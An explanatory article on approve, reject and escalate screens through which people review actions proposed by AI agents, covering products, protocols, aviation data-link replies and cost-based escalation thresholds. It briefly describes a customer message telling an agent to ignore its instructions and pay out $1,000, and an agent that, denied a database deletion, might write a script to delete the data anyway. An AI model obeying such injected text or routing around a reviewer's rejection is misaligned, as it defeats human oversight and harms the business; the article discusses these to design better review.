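# Approve, Reject and Escalate Interfaces for Human Review of AI-Proposed Actions

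## What approve, reject and escalate interfaces are

An approve, reject and escalate interface is a screen on which a person decides whether an AI system may carry out an action it has proposed, by choosing from a short, fixed list of responses. For example, an online shop might handle complaints with an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software. A customer writes that a laptop never arrived. The agent looks up the order, finds no delivery scan and proposes a $900 refund, but does not send the money. A support clerk gets a notice showing the customer's name, the amount and a line of explanation above three buttons: Approve, Reject and Escalate.

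The clerk is the reviewer, and the refund is the proposal. The buttons make up the response set, which is every answer the interface lets the reviewer give. Approve sends the refund, Reject stops it, and Escalate passes the decision to someone else, such as a supervisor or the fraud team. A reduced response set has only a few fixed answers, usually two to four, with little or no free text. The smallest reduced response set is a choice between allow and deny, according to the survey of agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

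People in many lines of work review actions proposed by software. Programmers allow or refuse the commands that coding agents want to run, and consumers confirm purchases that an assistant has prepared. Pilots, remote staff who support driverless cars, doctors, insurance employees and welfare officials also review such proposals. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the web-infrastructure company Cloudflare, adds financial approvals, content moderation and bulk changes to data. It gives four reasons for having a person approve actions: regulations may require it, payments and deletions are high-stakes, people catch errors the AI misses, and users feel more confident. Approval may not serve all these purposes at once, since a user who clicks approve without checking the action may feel reassured but catch no errors.

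### From proposal to record

Most of the agent's actions, such as reading orders and checking tracking numbers, never reach the clerk. The refund does because of a standing rule, which is an instruction set in advance that allows, blocks or sends to review a whole class of actions. The shop's rule might be that every refund above $200 needs human review. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a similar default rule, under which the payments company holds any refund requested with an "agent-tagged" key, the credential that identifies an AI agent. Administrators can narrow the rule to refunds above a chosen amount. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives a more general method, in which each of the agent's tools is rated as low, medium or high risk and a rating can trigger a pause. The rating depends on whether the tool can change anything, whether anyone can reverse the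 change, what permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake.

The order of the rules also matters. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules that deny an action come first, then rules that allow it, and a person reviews any action that neither set of rules covers.

An attacker may want to influence how cases are sorted. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer message that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and pay out $1,000. A language model that reads such a message while judging the request's risk might mark the request as harmless. For that reason, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, assigns the final decision on risk to fixed, rule-based code.

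The interface then shows the proposed action to the reviewer. AWS lists showing only the action, without the reasoning, the data behind it or the possible consequences, as a common mistake. For the laptop refund, the clerk would want to see the tracking history and the customer's earlier refunds as well as the amount. But an agent's full record of prompts, search results and intermediate text is too long to read, so someone has to select from it, and that may be the agent itself. Stripe, for example, lets the software that requested the refund attach a justification, so the clerk may be judging the request largely by that software's account of it.

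The agent pauses while it waits for a reviewer's answer. In LangChain's *Human in the loop*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, the software saves the state of the agent's work, halts, and resumes from that state once an answer arrives. The pause can be long, since a request at Stripe lapses only after 14 days without approval. Stripe also bars users from approving their own requests.

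Stripe's reviewers have only Approve and Deny. Where an Escalate button exists, pressing it keeps the action on hold and passes the decision on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as routing the decision to a higher authority while the original agent stays suspended. That authority may be a person, an agent with wider permissions or an external procedure. The word is also used for an earlier step. In DBOS's *Customer service*, a worked example for programmers, a refund "escalates" when the software sends it to an administrator's inbox, whereas on a reviewer's screen the word means a later handover from the reviewer to someone else.

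Software then carries out the clerk's decision. Stripe completes an approved refund automatically and discards a denied one without changing anything. It logs approval and success as separate events, since an approved action can still fail to execute.

The last stage is recording the review, and AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the times of the notice and the answer, the operation, the decision and any escalation. An auditor could tell from this log that a particular clerk approved the $900 four seconds after the notice arrived, but not whether the clerk looked at the tracking history.

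### Why so few answers

Approve, reject and escalate buttons limit a reviewer to three responses, but other interfaces allow more. In a free-text review, the clerk would write back ("refund the laptop but not the express delivery") and the agent would try again. With editing, the clerk changes the proposal directly, for example from $900 to $850, before letting it run. LangChain supports editing as well as approving, rejecting and replying to a question from the agent. *AgentClick* (2026) presents a system with browser pages where people edit an agent's draft emails, plans and code before approving them, and the system can keep their corrections for later sessions. The clerk could also ignore the agent, open the payment system and issue the refund by hand.

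A clerk who thinks $850 is the right refund has no button for that. Designers accept this limit partly because pressing a button takes less time than writing an instruction or correcting a draft, which matters to someone with two hundred requests to get through. Training is also simpler because a new clerk has only three outcomes to learn, and a manager can write the shop's policy in terms of them. The records are uniform too, so the shop can count how many refunds each clerk rejected last month, which would be much harder with free-text remarks.

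The software may be the biggest reason, because a paused program needs an answer it can act on. In the DBOS example, the administrator's click sends a web request whose address contains the decision and an identifier for the waiting refund, and the program then continues. LangChain can attach a schema, a machine-readable list of accepted answers, to each paused action. In one of its examples, the reviewer may only approve or reject a database command, but may also edit or reply directly to a request to write a file. If an answer does not fit the schema, the software raises an error and saves nothing.

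A decision written as an English sentence would have to be interpreted before it could take effect, quite possibly by the model whose proposal is under review. That would give the model back some of the discretion the review was meant to remove.

### Consent and exception

If the clerk never presses a button, the $900 refund isn't paid. Engineers call this management by consent, because nothing happens until a person agrees. The shop could instead have built the system to send the refund at five o'clock unless the clerk objects, which is management by exception. The screen might look almost the same, but the refund would go out even if the clerk was off sick and never saw it.

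Both ideas are decades older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report became the usual source for the ten-step scale known as the "levels of automation". According to a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they meant the scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. On level 1 the person does everything. On levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. On level 5, which includes the clerk's three buttons, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. On level 6, which includes the five-o'clock refund, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking and keeps the person less and less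 informed, until on level 10 it ignores the person.

Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, defined management by consent and management by exception for the cockpit. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it, which was the first case of management by consent in aircraft automation that Billings knew of. The flight computers of the time could otherwise work by exception, flying an entire route as programmed unless the pilots entered a change. Billings liked consent because it kept pilots aware of what the automation was about to do and gave them a chance to stop it, and thought it might become more important once "smart" decision-making systems arrived. But the consent had to be informed, and Billings wanted more research on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Billings warned that pilots resent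 tasks that exist only to prove they are still in the cockpit, and find ways around them.

Management by exception has older roots in factories and offices. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to writers on management such as Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that an assistant read the reports first and point out the unusually good and bad results to the manager. In the 1970s, engineers used a computer to do this screening.

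Knowing when to object is hard. Dekker and Woods (1999) took controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future air traffic system where aircraft would largely choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when needed. Stepping in early was hard for controllers to justify and added to their workload, but stepping in late meant taking over a situation that might already be getting worse. Dekker and Woods also describe steel plants of the 1970s, where supervisors could not tell how their intervention would interfere with the automation's own corrections and often left faults to grow. If every action needs the reviewer's consent, the reviewer doesn't have to decide when to step in, but every case has to wait for review.

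Airline pilots seem to weigh consent and exception in much the same way. The 206 pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as their reason. They moved towards exception when time was short, their workload was high or the task was not critical.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table of levels covered only "a single elemental decisive step" and that later researchers extended it to whole activities. In the refund example, the agent sits at level 5 when it proposes the payment, but it decided without asking anyone which records to look up and what to tell the clerk. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that gathering the options belongs low on the scale if the machine can filter them and the person has no other way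 to find out what they were. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* partly answers such complaints by noting that Sheridan and Verplank never intended the scale as guidance for designers. Still, when a shop promises "human approval for every refund", the approval covers only one step of a longer process.

### The names of the errors

A false approval occurs when the reviewer approves a proposal they should have stopped. For example, the clerk sends the $900 even though the customer had the laptop all along. A false rejection occurs when the reviewer stops a proposal that should have gone ahead, so an honest customer doesn't get the money.

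Rubber-stamping means approving an action without an examination that could have led to a different decision. The approval may still be correct, and if the agent is good, most rubber-stamped refunds will be, but the review contributes nothing to them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats this as a question of classification, holding that where approvals are pro forma, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than the level in the company's policy. If a clerk approves everything, a level 5 agent does what it would do without the clerk, after a short delay.

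Habituation is paying less attention to a kind of request after seeing it many times. A clerk who read the first twenty notices closely may skim the five-hundredth, whatever they think of the agent. Automation bias is giving a machine's recommendation more weight than the evidence warrants. In this case, the clerk opens the tracking history, sees a delivery scan that the agent missed, and approves the refund anyway. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right, so the clerk never opens the tracking history. All three can lead to the same false approval, but they probably need different remedies. Sending the clerk fewer requests might help with habituation, but it would do little for a clerk who sees the delivery scan and still believes the agent.

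## What each response option makes the system do

Buttons with the same label can do different things in different products. If the clerk presses Reject on the $900 refund, the agent might drop the complaint, propose $850 instead, or look for another way to send the $900. Engineers usually describe the software that determines the result as a state machine, a list of the states a request can be in and the events that move it from one state to another. The refund starts as pending. Approval moves it to running, after which it completes or fails, and rejection moves it to cancelled.

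A response option determines whether the action runs, whether the agent keeps working, what the system stores for next time, and what text the model gets back. Reviewers can usually find out whether the action ran, but they often have to guess the rest.

### Response sets in current products

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (May 2026) covers 21 agent products, 15 of which ask a person for approval while the agent is running. It draws on documentation, engineering blogs and other public material, so it may miss features that companies don't disclose. It sorts the sets of response options into five groups.

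ChatGPT Actions, which lets ChatGPT call outside services, gives the user only two options, allow and deny. Manus, a general-purpose agent, does the same by default. "Allow" runs one action and "deny" stops it. Neither choice applies to later requests, so the user gets the same prompt if the agent makes the same request again.

The most common group of options extends an approval to later actions. In the coding agent Claude Code, a user can answer "always allow", and the program then stops asking about that kind of action. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, accepts approvals that last a whole session. Manus also has an "Always Allow" option.

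LangChain lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject an action. The coding agent Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let the reviewer attach comments or changes to an approval. With Devin, the reviewer is asked to approve the plan and later the finished code, so one approval can cover a long series of commands. In Claude Code's default mode, the reviewer is asked about commands one at a time.

The last group has tiers, as in the code editor Cursor, where administrators can choose allow, warn, require step-up or deny. "Step-up" normally means a further check, such as a fresh login or a second person's approval. An administrator would normally set these tiers in advance, so they seem closer to standing rules than to buttons.

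None of the five groups has a plain Escalate button, possibly because so many of the products are coding tools and a programmer working alone has nobody to escalate to.

### How far "always" reaches

If a programmer answers "always allow" when an agent asks to delete a temporary file, the permission could cover that one file, every file in the folder, or the delete command anywhere on the computer. It could last for an hour, until the end of the session, or permanently.

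The Agent Client Protocol is a shared format for messages between coding agents and the programs that display their work. The *Tool Calls* page for version 1 lists four kinds of answer: allow once, allow always, reject once and reject always. "Always" means that the system remembers the choice, but version 1 doesn't define what the choice covers or when it expires.

In the version 2 draft of the Agent Client Protocol (2026) page *Tool Calls*, the agent program stores an "always" decision and chooses its scope (for example a tool, a command or a directory) and duration. The button's label should state the scope, and the agent should not go beyond it. The draft sets no maximum duration. The project published the draft on July 20, 2026, and may still change it while version 1 stays in use.

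The label on a response option matters because the agent that requests permission also keeps the list of permissions it has received. After an "always" decision, the client may still get a report of each action, but it gets no request, so it can't easily check whether the agent is staying within the scope the user agreed to.

The draft limits "allow once" to the operation the agent described, and the agent should ask again if the command or its target changes. But the draft also permits requests that describe no particular operation. *v2 Permission Requests*, by the developer benbrandt, gives the example of a prompt that reads only "Continue with elevated permissions?" It is not obvious what an "allow" would cover there. For security, the draft advises against software approving such a request automatically unless the user has chosen to allow everything.

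According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, each "always" answer also adds to what the agent may do without asking, and few products make these permissions easy to revoke. The survey names only Cursor's administrator policy and the agent OpenClaw as supporting revocation, although it elsewhere mentions that Claude Code users can narrow their permissions by editing a settings file, which they rarely do.

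The opposite answer, "reject always", is sometimes missing. In a feature request called *ACP* on Cursor's forum, a user pointed out that Cursor's command-line tool offered only allow once, allow always and reject once, so anyone who never wanted a certain tool to run had to refuse it every time. With those options, a user can permanently stop the prompts for a tool only by always allowing it.

### What the agent does next

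LangChain documents the exact text a model receives after each reviewer response. In its example, an agent proposes saving old orders to a file and then deleting them from a database. If the reviewer approves the save, the tool runs and the model receives the tool's ordinary output, a line reporting that it wrote 14 characters to the file. The line doesn't mention a reviewer, so it doesn't show the model whether a person approved the action or no approval was required.

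If the reviewer edits the file name, the tool runs with the new name. The model's message still contains the old one, so in the newer of LangChain's two review modes the software adds a note that a human replaced the call on purpose, with the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." LangChain recommends small edits, because after a large one the model may rethink its approach and run the tool several times.

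If the reviewer rejects the save, the tool doesn't run and the model gets an error containing the reviewer's message, such as an instruction to use another folder. If the reviewer typed nothing, the model gets a default message that the tool did not run, with an instruction not to retry the same call unless the user asks.

LangChain has a fourth answer, "respond", for tools whose only purpose is to ask the user a question. The tool doesn't run, and the person's reply goes to the model as a successful result. LangChain warns against using "respond" to refuse an action. If a reviewer used it to answer a request to delete files with "No, leave these alone", the model would receive those words as the output of a successful deletion.

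A rejection in LangChain stops one call, and the agent keeps working. Its next step depends largely on the message sent with the rejection. The default message is an instruction not to repeat the call, but the model could ignore it, and it covers only that call. An agent refused permission to delete the orders with a database command might write a script that deletes them, unless a standing rule also blocks that. For tools that change things, LangChain advises reviewers to state whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try a safer alternative, which they can't do with only a Reject button.

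To stop everything, a user needs a stronger command than Reject. In the version 2 draft of the Agent Client Protocol, the user can cancel the session's current work. The agent should then halt its model requests and tool calls as soon as possible, must treat any waiting permission requests as not approved, and should ignore answers that arrive late. Tasks the agent has listed as background work still keep running.

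An approval doesn't always run the action straight away. In Cloudflare's example for sensitive operations, several people have to approve, and each approval counts as one vote toward the required number. In another Cloudflare design, the model writes a program in which one step needs approval. When a reviewer approves the step, the system restarts the program from the top, replays the results of the finished steps from a log, runs the approved step and continues.

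The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services called servers, moved to a similar pattern in its July 28, 2026 version. A server that needs something from the user now ends its turn with a result marked "input required", and the application resends the original request with the user's answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Restarting and resuming can also cause errors. If a reviewer in LangChain sends several answers at once and one is invalid, the other actions can run while the screen still shows them as pending. If the reviewer answers again, those actions run twice, which in the clerk's case would mean $1,800 for one laptop. LangChain can also run a call that the reviewer rejected. This can happen when a developer has written a test to decide which calls need review, because LangChain repeats the test when the agent resumes. If the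 call no longer needs review under that test, the tool runs.

Agents may also fail to report a rejection correctly. Under the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) draft, an agent should report a refused call as cancelled or failed. An ACP bug report on Cursor's forum described rejections that Cursor's agent did not report to the client.

### Dismissal, silence and timeouts

People often close a prompt without choosing anything, and the Model Context Protocol has a separate response for this. When a server requests information from the user, or consent to open a web page, the application returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Decline" means that the user explicitly refused, and the server might then offer an alternative. "Cancel" means that the user dismissed the request without deciding, for example by pressing Escape, and the server might repeat the request later. A page that fails to load also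 counts as "cancel", so this response doesn't prove that anyone saw the request.

If the request was to open a payment page, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it. The server has to check separately whether the payment went through.

The Agent Client Protocol uses the same three answers when an agent asks for information. When an agent asks for permission to act, however, the protocol's version 2 draft uses a single result, "cancelled", whether the user closes the prompt, the client's own policy refuses the request or the task is cancelled. The agent must not go ahead after that result, and it must not treat an answer it doesn't recognise as approval. These rules are useful because a valid request may offer only one option, "allow", in which case a user who wants to refuse has to close the prompt.

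If nobody responds, LangChain leaves the request pending, whereas Stripe lets it lapse. Cloudflare's system can wait for months or years, but its example sets a seven-day limit, after which the developer's code has to escalate or reject the request. The sample code outputs "escalating to manager" and then stops with an error, so developers who copy it still have to write the code that contacts a manager. A second example schedules a reminder after four hours and escalation after 24. Cloudflare's sample audit table accepts only "approved" and "rejected" as decisions, so it cannot accurately record a request that timed out.

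A timeout could also approve the action, which would turn management by consent into management by exception. Some software approves actions without waiting at all. agentOS, a system for running agents described in Rivet's *Approvals*, automatically allows every permission request by default. Unless a developer changes that setting, no person reviews the agent's requests.

### How pilots answer air traffic control

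Aviation worked out many of these details long before AI agents existed. Over the oceans, controllers and pilots exchange short text messages through controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC). Both parties are people, but the pilot, much like the clerk, reads a message on a screen and chooses from a few fixed replies. The designers of CPDLC decided in advance which replies fit which message.

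*ENR 7.2 Data Link Procedures*, from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), gives every message a "response attribute". An instruction such as PROCEED DIRECT TO, followed by a position, has the attribute W/U, so the pilot can reply WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE or STANDBY. A yes-or-no question has the attribute A/N, and the replies are AFFIRM, NEGATIVE or STANDBY. For messages marked R, the expected reply is ROGER, which means only that the pilot has received the message. Messages marked Y, such as a request for a position report, need a full message in return, and those marked N normally need no reply.

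The rules also define when an exchange is over. WILCO and UNABLE close an instruction, and AFFIRM and NEGATIVE close a question. STANDBY tells the controller that someone has read the message and needs time, and the message stays open until the pilot answers it. None of the agent response sets described above has an equivalent. A programmer who needs ten minutes to check a command can only leave the prompt open, and the agent can't distinguish that from the programmer being away.

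CPDLC separates delivery from agreement. A LOGICAL ACKNOWLEDGEMENT confirms that a message arrived but leaves the instruction open. A reply of NOT CURRENT DATA AUTHORITY closes the instruction because the sender is not the control centre currently in charge of the flight. AI agent interfaces rarely give users a way to turn down a request because it came from the wrong sender.

This precision matters because a message about a clearance can look much like the clearance itself. PROCEED DIRECT TO a position is an instruction to fly there, while EXPECT DIRECT TO the same position is only notice that such a clearance may follow. OFFSET is an instruction to fly a parallel track at a given distance from the route, while WHEN CAN YOU ACCEPT, followed by the same distance and direction, is a question about the earliest time the crew could do so. A pilot who skimmed an EXPECT or WHEN CAN YOU ACCEPT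 message and noticed only the position or distance might change course without permission.

The fixed replies partly protect against this mistake. A pilot can't answer EXPECT DIRECT TO with WILCO, because that message takes ROGER. On aircraft with FANS 1/A, a widely used type of data link equipment, WHEN CAN YOU ACCEPT takes none of the short replies, so the crew has to send a full message back. But the same equipment treats that question as closed even if the controller still needs an answer. It also can't send UNABLE in reply to a message marked R, so a crew that objects has to find another way to say so.

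Cockpit buttons can again blur the distinction between obeying an instruction and acknowledging that one may be coming. In Boeing's *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, the crew can ACCEPT or REJECT a message. Accepting displays WILCO, ROGER or AFFIRM, depending on the message, and rejecting displays UNABLE or NEGATIVE. The crew can also attach a reason to a rejection. Since a pilot presses ACCEPT both to obey and to acknowledge, they have to read the reply on the display to see which they did. The shop's clerk gets less help, since pressing Approve usually just displays "approved".

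The table below groups the response options in these systems into approval, rejection and referral to someone else. Referral is the rarest, and where it exists, it is often triggered by a rule or timer rather than by the reviewer.

| Interface | Approval | Rejection | Referral | No decision yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's refund screen | Approve | Reject | Escalate | Action stays on hold |
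| Stripe refunds | Approve | Deny | None | Request lapses after 14 days |
| Agent Client Protocol permission requests | Allow once, allow always | Reject once, reject always, cancelled | None | Agent waits |
| Model Context Protocol requests to users | Accept | Decline | None | Cancel; the server may ask again |
| LangChain | Approve, edit | Reject | None | Request stays pending |
| Cloudflare approval example | Approve | Reject | By timer, if the developer builds it | Waits up to the time limit |
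| Cursor administrator tiers | Allow, warn | Deny | Step-up, if it calls in another person | None listed |
| CPDLC instruction | WILCO | UNABLE | None | STANDBY |
| CPDLC yes-or-no question | AFFIRM | NEGATIVE | None | STANDBY |
| CPDLC notice of a possible clearance | None; ROGER only confirms receipt | UNABLE, if the equipment can send it | None | STANDBY |

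## When to approve, reject or escalate: the decision thresholds

Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 1% chance that the customer asking for the $900 refund is lying. Approving the refund may still be the wrong choice, because a false approval costs the shop far more than a false rejection, and asking a supervisor takes only a few minutes. The clerk can find the best choice by comparing the average loss from approving, rejecting and escalating.

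### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the proposal is harmful, A the cost of a false approval, R the cost of a false rejection and E the cost of escalating. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing and that the supervisor is always right. The expected cost of each answer, meaning its average over many similar cases, is then:

- Approve costs pA, since the shop loses A only if the proposal is harmful.
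- Reject costs (1 − p)R, since the shop loses R only if the proposal is harmless.
- Escalate costs E in both cases.

Approving has a lower expected loss than escalating when pA < E, which means p < E/A. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than escalating when (1 − p)R < E, which means p > 1 − E/R. So the clerk should approve when p is below E/A, reject when p is above 1 − E/R, and escalate in between.

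Suppose a false approval costs the shop $1,000, made up of the $900 refund and the time spent chasing it. A false rejection costs only $20, for an angry phone call and a voucher, because an honest customer gets the refund in the end. Escalating costs $5 of a supervisor's time. The clerk should then approve when the chance of fraud is below 0.5%, reject when it is above 75%, and escalate otherwise. At 1% the clerk should escalate, even though 99 out of 100 such refunds are fine.

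The thresholds change with the size of the refund. If a false approval costs only $50, the clerk can approve anything below 10%, while the upper threshold stays at 75% because it does not depend on A. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar credit card example, in which approving a fraudulent purchase loses the full amount and refusing an honest one annoys a customer. With Elkan's figures, the card company should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 purchase only once it passes 23%.

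Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines. The shop owes an honest customer the $900 refund, so keeping that money isn't a gain. If the clerk counted it as a saving, rejecting would look cheaper than approving in every case, and the best policy would seem to be to refuse all refunds.

### What a missing button costs

Without an Escalate button, as at Stripe, there is a single threshold where pA = (1 − p)R, or p = R/(A + R). For the $900 refund, that is about 2%. The table shows what the shop loses without an Escalate button if the clerk always picks the cheaper of the other two options.

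| Chance of harm | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Cost of escalating | Extra cost without Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10.00 | $19.80 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2% | $20.00 | $19.60 | $5.00 | $14.60 |
| 30% | $300.00 | $14.00 | $5.00 | $9.00 |

At 30% a clerk with two buttons should reject, and so will turn away seven honest customers for every three dishonest ones.

Escalation is most valuable near 2%, where the clerk has the least reason to prefer approving or rejecting. It is worthwhile only if E/A is below 1 − E/R, which simplifies to E < AR/(A + R). Here the limit is $19.61, so if a supervisor's time cost $25 per case, the clerk should never escalate.

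### Earlier versions of the rule

Engineers, doctors and computer scientists have all worked out versions of this rule. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Chow called this "reject", but it corresponds to the clerk's Escalate button. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the two-class version, in which either mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. The system gives one answer when the probability is below c, the other when it is above 1 − c, and declines in between. This is the clerk's rule with A and R both equal to 1. Chow also worked out the trade-off between errors and refusals, and showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how its refusal rate changes with the threshold. In principle, a shop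 could estimate its clerks' mistakes from their escalations, but only if their probabilities were accurate.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied the idea to doctors, who can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test first. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test if it is in between. Testing gives the doctor new information, whereas Chow's system simply declines to decide. But the test result may be wrong, and the test may harm the patient.

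The third option isn't always worthwhile. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013), Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues calculated thresholds for Burkina Faso using data from 5,220 patients. World Health Organization guidance was to test people with a fever before treating them for malaria. But for children under five in the rainy season, 63% of fevers were due to malaria, the disease was dangerous, and the drug was cheap and safe. A test was worth at most €0.44 and cost €0.71, so Bisoffi and colleagues recommended treating these children without one.

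For older children and adults in the same season, Bisoffi and colleagues found that nurses should test if only deaths are counted. When they also counted the price of tests and drugs, and valued a prevented death at €3,150, they found that nurses should neither test nor give the standard drug.

Yao (2012), in *三支决策* ("Three-Way Decisions"), adapts a story that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. A couple are making an omelette with six eggs, five of which are already in the bowl. The husband can't decide whether to add the sixth egg or throw it away, since it might be bad. His wife tells him to break it into a second bowl and look. If washing a bowl is as bad as losing a tenth of an egg, then under the clerk's formula they should add the egg directly if the chance that it is bad is below 2%, and throw it away if the chance is above 90%.

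Yao finds this general pattern in journal editing (accept, reject or ask for revisions) and in Abraham Wald's statistical tests of the 1940s, where the researcher accepts a hypothesis, rejects it or collects more data. Yao also allows a separate cost for each combination of answer and outcome, so escalating a harmless proposal can cost more than escalating a harmful one. Suppose an escalation costs $15 if the customer is honest, because they have to wait two days for the supervisor, but $5 if the customer is a fraudster. The clerk should now approve when the chance of fraud is below 1.5% and reject when it is above 50%, so fewer refunds go to the supervisor.

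### When the supervisor can be wrong

Supervisors make mistakes too. Let s be the share of harmful proposals that the supervisor stops and h the share of harmless ones that the supervisor lets through. Escalating then costs E + p(1 − s)A + (1 − p)(1 − h)R, because the shop pays for the supervisor's time and also for the supervisor's errors. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the matching thresholds for medical tests. In the clerk's terms they are:

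- approve below (E + (1 − h)R) / (sA + (1 − h)R)
- reject above (hR − E) / (hR + (1 − s)A)

With a perfect supervisor, s and h are both 1 and the formulas reduce to E/A and 1 − E/R. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on both kinds of refund, the approval threshold rises only from 0.5% to 0.8%, but the rejection threshold falls from 75% to 11%. Even with a supervisor who is right 99% of the time, the rejection threshold falls to about 50%.

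A supervisor's rare mistakes are expensive when many of the escalated refunds are bad. At p = 30%, escalating to a supervisor who is right 90% of the time costs $5 for the time, $30 for the bad refunds that get through and $1.40 for the good ones refused. The total is $36.40, compared with $14 for rejecting straight away. So if the supervisor is fallible, the clerk should still escalate refunds that look slightly odd, but should reject the very suspicious ones.

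Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a similar rule for an AI agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. An agent about to answer should hand over when its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the loss from handing over and L is the loss from a wrong answer. The basic version assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on every case. That seems optimistic for supervisors, since a refund that puzzles the clerk may well puzzle the supervisor too. E also varies in practice, because a supervisor with a long queue takes longer to answer.

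### When the clerk can't estimate the odds

So far we have assumed that the clerk knows p. Real clerks don't, but often this doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a system with an 80% cutoff gives the same answer at 88% as at 96%. Likewise, a clerk who can't tell a 10% risk from a 60% one should escalate both.

The lower threshold is harder to judge because a clerk would need to see the outcomes of a great many similar refunds to tell a 0.5% risk (one bad refund in 200) from a 1% risk (two in 200). Misjudging the risk is also expensive. If the clerk approves a refund with a 3% risk, thinking it is 0.3%, the expected cost is $30, whereas escalating would have cost $5.

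According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class work better. Some classifiers give probabilities that are far too extreme but still rank cases in roughly the right order, and for these Elkan recommends finding the threshold by trial on real data. A shop could do the same if its clerks were good at ranking refunds by how suspicious they were, even if they were bad at assigning probabilities to them.

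Language models have trouble with probabilities too. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on past human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The models were usually told how accurate such predictions were. The estimated accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time ranged from 53% to over 100%, so at least one model would mostly escalate even if its predictions were always right. When they weren't told the accuracy, the models overestimated it in 66% of 304 comparisons.

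The models applied the rule better with help. When the prompt stated that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and GPT-5-mini also had more time to reason, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the expected-cost calculation, and it became almost perfect. When they removed the note on accuracy, however, the model made up its own figures and its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic was easy to teach, but the model still needed to be given the probability. Shaikh's proof also shows that the accuracy of this probability matters, because the extra cost of a badly timed handover is limited by the error in the agent's estimate of its own chances.

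A reviewer who ignores probability gets no benefit from a third option besides approve and reject. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* treats doctors' decisions as a mix of intuition and calculation. In this model, a doctor who relies only on intuition sees a yes-or-no choice and gains nothing from the third option, ordering a test. A clerk who decides by gut feeling might leave the Escalate button unused for the same reason.

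### Adding an Edit button

An edit can make a risky proposal safer. Suppose the clerk can change the refund to $100 now and the rest once the courier has confirmed the loss. This costs $2 in time and annoyance and reduces the loss from a false approval to $100, so the expected cost is $2 + $100p. Approving unchanged is then best only when p is below about 0.2%, editing is best from there to 3%, and escalating is best from 3% to 75%. At p = 1%, editing has an expected cost of $3, compared with $5 for escalating. With the option to edit, the clerk would edit some refunds that would otherwise have been approved and some that would have gone to the supervisor.

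Editing also shows a weakness in the basic rule, which treats every proposal as either harmful or harmless. If the correct refund is $850, the agent's $900 proposal is only partly harmful, because it overpays by $50.

### Whose costs count

A, R and E are the shop's costs, but the clerk makes the decision and may weigh the outcomes differently. If a clerk's manager complains only about delays, the clerk's own A is zero, and self-interest favors approving everything. A clerk who is blamed only for disasters has an R of zero and a selfish reason to reject anything that carries any risk. The table gives milder cases, using the clerk's own values for A, R and E.

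| What the clerk answers for | A | R | E | Approve below | Reject above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the shop's costs | $1,000 | $20 | $5 | 0.5% | 75% |
| Mostly delays | $10 | $20 | $5 | 50% | 75% |
| Mostly disasters | $1,000 | $1 | $5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mostly disasters, and escalating passes on the blame | $1,000 | $1 | $0.10 | 0.01% | 90% |

The clerk who worries about delays approves a refund with a 30% chance of fraud, which costs the shop $300 on average instead of $5. The clerk who worries about disasters rejects a refund with a 0.3% chance of fraud, which costs the shop about $20 instead of $3. If escalating also shifts the blame to the supervisor, this clerk escalates nearly everything. All three clerks may be equally good at spotting fraud.

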